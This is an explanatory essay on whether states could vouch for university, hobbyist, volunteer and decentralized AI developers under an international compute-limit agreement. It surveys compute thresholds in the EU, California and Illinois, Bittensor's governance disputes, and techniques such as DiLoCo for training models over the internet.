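# AI developers that no government can vouch for: open-source, academic and decentralized projects under an international agreement

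## What a national pledge on AI would cover

An international agreement to limit AI development would be a treaty, or something close to one, in which states promise to keep the training of powerful AI models within agreed limits. States have not concluded such an agreement, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted one. Most of the people who train models work outside government, in companies and universities, and some work at home. Each government would therefore be making a promise about what other people do, and the promise would be only as reliable as the government's knowledge of those people and its power over them. A company with a headquarters and a data center is easy to find, but it is harder to keep track of a university lab, a hobbyist who alters a model that somebody else published, or a project that pools computers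 from a dozen countries.

### What there is to count

Developers make current AI models by training them. A program processes a large amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. These numbers, called weights, are for most purposes the model itself, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 16-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick.

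Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.

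Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's 2022 data-center chip. A thousand chips that are half as fast as an H100 make 500 H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format common in training. Actual speed is lower because no large run keeps every chip busy. If chips average 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 29 days for 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months for 10^26. Both amounts of computation recur in the laws below. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, puts the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros.

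Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Anyone with the hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it and modify it on machines the developer does not control. The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further, generally at a small fraction of the original cost. For example, a hospital's research group might fine-tune an open-weight model for an afternoon on a few thousand clinical notes, paying only for that afternoon while also benefiting from the original training.

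Most proposals would limit training compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, gives the reasons. The most capable models require compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can detect large clusters of chips by the space and electricity they use. Chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, so a government can withhold them. Engineers can also measure what the chips do. Few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

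Pistillo and colleagues add that training compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the run starts and others can verify it afterwards. But they warn that compute does not track every risk, and that better algorithms could greatly reduce how much of it an advanced model needs. They would use a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, as a filter that triggers a closer look. They also see it as an advantage that such thresholds exempt small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. This helps a regulator who wants to concentrate on the riskiest models, but a state's promise about everyone on its territory still covers the people who are exempt, and the state knows less about them.

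### From a state's promise to a developer's computer

In a national pledge on AI, a government would promise other governments that, for example, nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size. The promise does not by itself oblige a private lab to do anything, so the legislature or an agency has to write a rule, decide whom it applies to and attach a penalty. The other governments have no particular reason to take the promise on trust, so they look for ways to check that it is being kept. The Board defines verification, in general terms, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

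The Board describes a scheme that computer scientists were discussing at the time. A company that wanted to train a very capable model would first notify its host government or a designated international body. The compute provider, a firm that owns data centers and rents out time on their chips, would check the notification before giving the company access. Governments could build a licensing system on top of this, with large-scale compute reserved for registered developers from participating countries. The Board points out that private firms already do comparable work in other industries, such as airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking their customers' identities.

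The Board names four means of verification: audits, if the developer grants access; software records that are difficult to falsify; hardware that attests to what the chips did; and reports from employees, if the law protects them. In the Board's view, developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight. The hardware is not ready yet. On the most optimistic estimate, chips with built-in verification that rival states would accept could be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars. On the most pessimistic, they are impossible to build.

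The scheme works through large customers, reaching a developer when it needs more chips than it owns. At the outset it would apply only to large training runs, so as not to burden smaller entities. The Board notes that developers can avoid the scheme by renting capacity in a different jurisdiction. The hospital group in the example above could also avoid it by fine-tuning on a machine it already has, without notifying a government or asking a provider for anything. Whether that matters depends on what such a group can build, but the scheme would not bring the group to its government's attention.

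### How few developers present instruments reach

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest and narrowest instrument. President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, attended the meeting but did not sign.

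Under the accord, a company that develops or deploys frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, should

- set up internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
- give an internal team the power to test those controls,
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- have an independent committee of its board of directors oversee the whole.

No court can enforce these measures, though the document leaves open that they may later become law. Trump called the document "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

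The accord is a weak basis for a national pledge even for the six companies, because a government can hardly guarantee to other countries what it has only requested at home. It provides no basis for a pledge covering other developers. Its controls assume that a developer has staff for an internal review team, money for an auditor and a board of directors that can form a committee. A volunteer project with no board could not form that committee even if it wanted to.

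In the United States, binding rules on AI come mainly from individual states. At the federal level, President Biden's October 2023 executive order contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

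Three laws show where thresholds are now set. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets its threshold in *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text as of July 2026). California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces it as *California SB 53* (2025). Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

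| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP in total | None | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and classes it as posing "systemic risk" |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Over $500 million a year, affiliates included, for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports for all above the compute line; a published safety framework only for those above both lines |
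| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit for those above both lines; framework and audit start in 2028 |

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois and New York have similar laws, and the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. None of the three laws in the table caps training. They require developers to assess, publish and report, so a country that had promised to keep training below some limit would need a further law to set that limit.

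The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one and applies regardless of a developer's income. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A university or volunteer network that trained a large enough model would therefore fall into the same category as Google. In December 2024 the Commission said that "a handful of companies" made such models, but the number has probably grown. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. There may be fewer developers than models, because one company may train several. Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend the threshold when the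 state of the art requires it. EU law will extend to smaller developers each year unless the Commission raises the threshold to keep the law limited to the largest firms.

California's legislature targeted the largest firms. It said it aimed to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same list of findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

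The revenue test would spare a nonprofit collective with no revenue from several duties, even if it managed to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. In both California and Illinois, the collective would be a "frontier developer". It would have to publish a short transparency report with a contact channel, the release date, the intended uses and a few similar items. It would also have to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in Illinois. But because it would not be a "large frontier developer", it would need no safety framework, no quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and, in Illinois, no auditor. It might not be penalized even for failing to report an incident. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed before enactment imposes civil penalties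 only on large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

From January 2027, Illinois also requires large frontier developers to file a yearly statement with their names, their addresses and, for private companies, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. A government that must answer for a developer needs about that much information to start with, but the Illinois rule does not provide it for developers below the revenue threshold. Illinois defines a "person" broadly enough to include individuals, associations and groups of people who act in concert, so a loose online collective could qualify as a developer, but the agency in charge would still have to find out who belongs to it.

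Fine-tuning is hard to fit into any of these definitions. Both American statutes add the compute of later fine-tuning to that of the original run, so a company can't escape them by splitting one large run into several small ones. But California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. On a plain reading, somebody who downloads another developer's model trained with 10^26 operations and adds a small amount of training stays outside the law. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a separate threshold for such cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That threshold would have covered wealthy companies but hardly any hobbyists.

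The California legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, with input from academics, the open-source community and others. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who falls under the law. Foreign governments would also want to know whether they could verify who falls under a national pledge. There are at least plausible ways to check this for a training run on rented chips in a commercial data center.

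University labs, small companies, people who modify published models and networks whose members pool their computers all fall below the thresholds. Can a state answer for what they do, and if not, what should an agreement between states do about them?

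## Which developers are hard for a government to oversee

A government can answer for a developer if it can find somebody to give an order to, make that person obey, and be confident that the work then stops. Four questions show how close it comes:

- Is there an identifiable legal person behind the work, such as a company, a university, a foundation or a named individual?
- Are that person and everybody who does the work within one jurisdiction?
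- Does the work depend on something the state controls, such as grants, a supply of chips or time on a public supercomputer?
- Could one order stop the work?

The most important question is whether a single order would stop the work, and the other three mostly help explain the answer. If no single order would stop it, the government may still be able to slow the work down, but it cannot honestly assure other states that the work will end. A government has some power even over developers it cannot identify if they depend on goods whose sale it can restrict, such as chips.

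### University labs

Apertus, a family of open-weight language models from 2025, is among the easiest projects for a government to oversee. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on Alps, the center's machine in Lugano. These institutions are all in Switzerland and largely publicly funded. They choose their own research, but the federal government could stop a successor model by withholding funds.

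Swiss academics have unusually good hardware. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the chips they could use. A Swiss respondent mentioned a coming supply of H100s for all Swiss universities, and the team checked the number and found it was 10,000. A single project using all of them could pass the EU's threshold in about a month.

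Most of the other respondents could use between one and eight chips for a few days at a time, or for weeks at best. Only 10 percent had access to any H100s, and 41 percent said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Most used their chips to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones; 17 percent trained models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion weights. Eight A100s, Nvidia's data-center chip before the H100, running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

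An earlier survey of language researchers in universities and companies, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found a similar shortage. Of the 229 people who answered the question, 62 percent had fewer than eight chips, and 88 percent had access to less than a tenth of the total. Both samples are small, and chips have improved since, though faster chips would not close a gap of 320 years.

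The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme of checks by cloud providers would miss most academics. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing and typically worked on their institution's own hardware. Buying is cheaper in the long run. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A government could instead ask the universities, which know what they have bought and who has an account on their clusters.

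### Hobbyists and volunteers

A hobbyist who fine-tunes published models at home may have equipment as good as a small college's. One professor in the 2024 survey, at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, graphics cards that cost about $1,300 each at the time.

Hobbyists are hard to oversee because the government has no reason to know they exist. A hobbyist has no grant or employer for the work, rents no computing power, and uses a graphics card that shops also sell for gaming. Each is one person in one country, so the police could visit any hobbyist they knew about, and an order would stop that person. But the government's promise under the agreement would cover every hobbyist in the country, so it would have to identify each one and issue a separate order.

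Groups of volunteers are easier to find, at least when they attempt something large. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord, with no legal entity, and trained its early models on computers that companies lent it. In 2023 it became a nonprofit institute with donations from several technology companies. BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM in 2022, brought together about a thousand researchers from dozens of countries. The American company Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French state gave them time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

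Both groups had scattered members, so no single government could have given orders to all of them. But neither group owned the machines for its largest models, so a government could have stopped the work by cutting off access to them. France could have stopped BLOOM by withdrawing the computing time. Governments have less of this power over smaller models. EleutherAI's Pythia-1B, with a billion weights, originally took 64 chips for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed parts of the same training on smaller machines and estimated that four A100s could complete it in 18 days with the best settings. A group that only wants models of that size does not need to borrow machines.

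### Distributed and decentralized training

Projects that train one model on computers in many places are harder to classify, partly because people use the same word for quite different arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work across data centers that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community provides the computers and no central body coordinates them.

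"Decentralized" training can mean training across several data centers or training by a pool of small contributors, and confusing the two can lead to the wrong conclusion about oversight. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* uses the first meaning. In that article, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that governments could still keep track of who trains the most capable models, since only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity, however they spread it out. This is a good argument about training across data centers, but it does not apply to a pool of small contributors, who would not be among those companies. Such a pool may also be too weak to compete with them, however.

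Kryś and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of centralization. In algorithmic centralization, the participating computers combine their results through a single server. In operational centralization, an organization assigns each computer its work, monitors whether it is working and manages the resources. A pure peer-to-peer network would have neither. Newcomers would join without anyone's approval, other members would check their work using cryptographic proofs, and if some computers dropped out, the rest would reorganize and continue. A government would have only the individual members to give orders to.

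According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol was fully decentralized in this sense in mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for this. They still describe INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model by the company Prime Intellect, as decentralized because many parties in different places contributed computers to it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B* that only approved parties could contribute. In practice, people call a training run decentralized if independent parties contribute the computers, and most such runs have an organizer.

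### Companies that pool other people's computers

Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research are investor-funded start-ups that work on this kind of training. Kryś and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 Nous had raised $50 million, Prime Intellect $20 million and Pluralis $7.6 million, and that the six most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in total. That total would pay for a few training runs at the EU threshold.

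Decentralized projects plan to go much further than they have so far. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes Pluralis's goal of building an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies. Volunteers would train its models on ordinary consumer computers, and the network's rules would govern the resulting models. Long expects a network that rewards its members to attract far more computing power than one that relies on goodwill, citing Bitcoin, whose miners used an estimated average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. A government would have great difficulty overseeing such a network, partly by design, since Long wants to guarantee that people keep access to the models.

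The runs that these companies have organized were easier to control. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 groups of machines, with 112 H100s in total. Both it and Consilience, a model that Nous began training in 2025, admitted only participants on an approved list. Prime Intellect and Nous are American companies, so the United States could probably end such a run by ordering the company to stop. The contributors' governments have less power. If one of them orders its citizens to withdraw, the project can replace the lost computers, because its software lets participants join and leave. A state can therefore answer for a pooled project much more easily if the organizer is based there than if only some of the contributors are.

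### A network that anyone can join

Bittensor, a network built on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers share), has no approved list. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* describes a network of more than a hundred subnets, each devoted to one kind of AI task. The owner of a subnet pays a registration fee and sets its rules. Participants called miners do the work, others called validators grade it, and the network pays both in a digital token named TAO. The money ultimately comes from people who buy the token. Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, was among the investors in the subnet relevant here.

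Subnet 3, then named Templar, belonged to the company Covenant AI. In March 2026 the company presented Covenant-72B, a language model whose training its developers call the largest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone could take part in the training without permission. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a blockchain services company, describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections.

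Lidin and colleagues, who built the model, expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips (the generation after the H100), which is more computing power than a hobbyist would usually have. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about 20. Their anonymity would make it hard for a court to act against them, but a government can restrict the sale of their chips, which are expensive data-center equipment.

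The run also had several points of control. In each round, a validator scored the participants' updates to the model and chose which to include. Participants exchanged the updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company. But each participant combined the chosen updates on its own machine, so no central server held the only current copy of the model. Covenant AI therefore removed some of the algorithmic centralization that Kryś and colleagues describe, but much less of the operational centralization.

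Bittensor's underlying ledger is even more centralized. Miners can join the network freely, but the Opentensor Foundation, which Bittensor's founding team set up, controls the validation of the ledger. *Governance of Permissionless Blockchain Networks*, a Federal Reserve note (Seira, Allen and colleagues, 2024), defines a blockchain as permissionless if every participant can read, submit and validate transactions, and as permissioned if a central authority selects the validators. By this definition, Bittensor's ledger is permissioned.

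Bittensor's February 2026 roadmap describes it as an "operationally centralized project" in transition. Three developers appointed by the foundation each hold a key, and any two of them can change the software that runs the network. There is no voting on the ledger, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. A government would need to be able to compel two of the three developers to have the rules rewritten.

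The foundation has shown that it can stop the network. When a thief began draining users' accounts in July 2024, the foundation noticed after 20 minutes, and 15 minutes later it had cut the validators off from other computers and halted all transactions, as The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports. Nobody has tried halting the ledger to stop a training run, but doing so would interrupt the payments and the coordination that depends on them. The miners would still have their copies of the model and might find another way to continue, presumably without pay.

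However, the developer Covenant AI announced on April 9, 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves controlled the three key holders in practice, had cut off payments to Covenant's subnets and changed the network whenever he liked. Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend payments and had no more privileges than any other token holder. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the key holders. He has since conceded in an essay, summarized in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, that Bittensor is not yet decentralized in the way that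 Bitcoin is.

Training on Subnet 3 resumed almost at once. BlockEden.xyz reports that miners restarted Covenant's subnets from published code with no central operator, and takes this as evidence that the network is decentralized. TAO Daily, a community news site, instead reports in *teutonic is live* that Steeves replaced Covenant's system with his own, Teutonic, which started on April 13. Later events fit TAO Daily's account better. In August the subnet published a model with 8.6 billion weights, and its Hugging Face entry, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, lists Steeves first among the four people to cite for the technical report. The miners chose their own data, methods and hardware, but the organizers ran the competition that decided whose version was kept.

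The subnet therefore had a new organizer within four days of losing the old one. A government order shutting down Covenant AI would probably have achieved no more than its voluntary departure did. The government would also have had to act against the foundation or Steeves, and it might not have had jurisdiction over either.

Even this may not remain possible. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would let up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners review the three key holders' decisions and cancel them by majority vote. The plan was not yet in force when Bittensor updated the page in August 2026. The foundation also plans to dissolve itself, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. If it does, the network will continue, but governments will lose the most obvious legal person to send an order to.

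For now, Kryś and colleagues' 2025 finding still fits the best-documented projects. Bittensor has open membership, but a few people control it. Newer designs also remain partly centralized. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes splitting a model into blocks that small computers could train separately. But in the paper's own shared test, run on a single machine with eight chips, a coordinator still combined the results.

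### Publishing weights is a separate matter

The governments of DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Z.ai in Beijing and Mistral in Paris can oversee them about as easily as the American government can oversee OpenAI. These companies publish the weights of many of their models, and people often group them with volunteer projects as "open-source AI". The table compares them with the other developers.

| Developer | Identifiable legal person? | Within one jurisdiction? | Depends on something the state controls? | Could one order stop the work? |
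|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab with a public supercomputer (Apertus) | Yes | Yes | Yes: public money and the machine | Yes |
| Ordinary university lab | Yes | Yes | Partly: grants, but the university owns the chips | Yes, for each lab |
| Lone hobbyist | Yes, but usually unknown to the state | Yes | Hardly: an ordinary graphics card | Only for that one person |
| Volunteer community (EleutherAI, BigScience) | Yes, the institute or the coordinating company | Organizer yes, members no | For large models, where a state provides or can restrict the machines | For large models, usually |
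| Company-run pool (Prime Intellect, Nous) | Yes | Company yes, contributors no | Partly: data-center chips | Probably, if the company's home state gives it |
| Open-membership network (Templar on Bittensor) | Foundation and subnet owner yes, many miners no | No | Partly: data-center chips | Not an order to the developer; perhaps one to the foundation |
| Company that publishes weights (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral) | Yes | Yes, for the most part | Yes: large numbers of chips, business licenses | Yes, for new training |

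Publishing a model's weights has little bearing on whether a government can stop the developer from training another model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but an order from the Chinese government would still stop its next training run, because the company has managers, employees and data centers that the government can find. People who had already downloaded DeepSeek's models would still have their copies.

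Developers who publish nothing can also be hard for a government to oversee. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home and shows it to nobody is harder to notice than a volunteer group that discusses its plans on a public server. A rule aimed at "open-source developers" would apply to DeepSeek and Mistral, which their governments could already vouch for, but not to this hobbyist.

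## How models are trained over the internet and how large they could become

Other governments would have little reason to worry about a pool of computers that could train only weak models. The strength of the models a pool can train depends on how fast the connections between its members are and how many chips they contribute. Since 2023, engineers have learned to train over connections that would once have been thousands of times too slow, but no pool has yet gathered more than a small fraction of the chips in a large data center.

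### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how far and in which direction to change each weight in the model. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for each weight. The most common way to share this work among machines is data parallelism, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The machines average their gradients before any of them starts the next step, to keep the copies identical.

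In a data center, a whole training step can take less than a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts data transfer at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines. The internet connections it considers carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between machines. Messages also take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to arrive over the internet, compared with a few millionths of a second in a data center.

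An example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, shows what this does to a large model. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. (Tokens in this sense are words or fragments of words and have nothing to do with digital tokens such as TAO.) With 63 million tokens per batch, the training took about 235,000 steps. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, and each machine has to send and receive the whole gradient once per step, one exchange takes

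2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

and 235,000 exchanges take about 5,000 years. If the participants were willing to wait ten minutes per exchange, they could train a model with about 600 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Covenant-72B.

The failure of one machine also stops an ordinary training run, because no step can finish until every machine has finished its part. Avraham and colleagues mention that Meta's engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. Meta owned the machines, so its engineers could replace a broken one and resume from the last saved copy. In a pool of volunteers, somebody may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make hardly any progress.

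### Local steps, averaging and compression

Most projects that train over the internet build on *DiLoCo* (2023) by Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each participant trains alone for a while, and the participants combine their results only occasionally. One round goes as follows:

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
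2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights from θ. The difference, Δ, records how far the local training has moved the model.
4. The participants exchange their differences and average them.
5. Each one applies the average to θ, so that all of them again hold the same model, and the next round begins.

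With R participants, the simplest version of the last step is

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R,

where α sets how much of the average to apply. Douillard and colleagues also add some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum.

The participants now communicate once every H steps instead of at every step. With eight participants, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. By Epoch AI's reading, performance fell slightly at 500 local steps. In the DeepSeek example, communicating 500 times less often would shorten the 5,000 years to ten.

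Ten years is still too long, so developers also reduce the amount of data in each exchange. They can use fewer bits for each number (Prime Intellect used 8 instead of 32 for INTELLECT-1) or send only the largest changes. Lidin and colleagues did both for Covenant-72B. Their software divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and selects the 64 largest changes in each block. Each selected change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

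Each participant stores the changes it does not send, because discarding them would harm the model. It adds most of their value to its changes in the next round, so a small change that recurs eventually becomes large enough to send. With 30 local steps per round and 146-fold compression, each participant sends about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the DeepSeek example would then need a little over a year of communication. However, each participant downloads the selected changes of all the others, so it receives more data in a larger group.

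The chips may also stand idle during an exchange. INTELLECT-1's participants trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 exchanging results, so their chips were working 82 percent of the time. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were working 94.5 percent of the time, even though the model was seven times larger. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of the remaining wait, in which participants exchange one group of weights at a time while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that this would have let Prime Intellect train a model twice as large over the same connections.

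Google has developed the method further for its own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a simulation of eight data centers in which the method cut the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent with the method and 64.4 percent with conventional training. This is distributed rather than decentralized training, since one company owns all the machines, but the results suggest that low-communication training reduces quality only slightly when the participants are a few well-equipped sites.

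### Splitting a model among home computers

In all the runs described so far, each participant holds the whole model, which excludes most hobbyists once the model is large. Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report by the company Macrocosmos.

Other projects divide the model among computers instead. A language model consists of layers that process the text one after another, and in pipeline parallelism each computer holds only a few of them. It receives results from the computer holding the previous layers, does its own calculations and passes the new results on. A consumer graphics card can therefore help train a model far too large for its memory.

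Splitting a model across computers slows training over the internet, because the computers have to exchange intermediate results at every pass and can't save them up to send later. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, calculates the delay for a model with 7.5 billion weights and 32 layers. The results for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is on a different computer, the text takes almost three minutes to get through the model once, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis therefore designed its models so that the intermediate results take up a hundredth of the space, which reduces each transfer to 0.05 seconds.

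Larger models make training over the internet easier. As Epoch AI explains, when developers widen a model's layers, the amount of calculation grows with the square of the width, but the data the computers must send grows only in proportion to the width. The computers therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Pluralis trained its 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. In 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B in what Avraham and colleagues describe as an open run, using 330 contributed computers over 40 days. Most were consumer machines on ordinary internet connections. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven parts, so none could have copied the whole, but Pluralis hosted the services that saved the run's progress.

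### What it costs to add participants

Besides leaving chips idle, DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently as participants are added, because each one spends most of a round working without the others' latest results. Epoch AI estimates, based on experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

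If each further eightfold increase in participants multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data center to get the same result. Epoch AI presents this as a naive estimate, and it extrapolates a long way from eight participants. By the same rule, a group of 20, the most that could contribute to one round of Covenant-72B's training, would lose a little under half of its compute.

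Splitting the model makes training less efficient. Avraham and colleagues found that Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have, though it predicted text about as accurately as the same model trained in one place. Averaging also often fails when computers join and leave. In the earlier Pluralis run, some computers averaged their results with only 10 percent of the others in their group. Experiments with a smaller model suggest that these failures reduce quality only when fewer than about 85 percent of the computers take part. Quality recovered once the failing computers were gone.

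Participants in an open training run may cheat. On Bittensor, where participants earn money, someone might submit random numbers or copy another's work. Covenant-72B's validator therefore tested a sample of the submissions by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the model's predictions improved. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. If the participant had trained honestly, the model should improve more on the assigned data. If it improved less, the participant received a negative score.

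Epoch AI expects that developers will eventually be able to complete large runs despite unreliable computers and dishonest participants. Macrocosmos's experience suggests that solving these problems can take time. Cruz reports that the company opened its network to everyone in June 2025, aiming to train a model with 15 billion weights, but that overload and attacks made the system collapse almost immediately. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size and ran more than 700 experiments on it.

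### The runs so far

A language model's training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Computers |
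|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Machines of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 17 participants at a time, most with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 A100s |
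| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330, mostly consumer machines |

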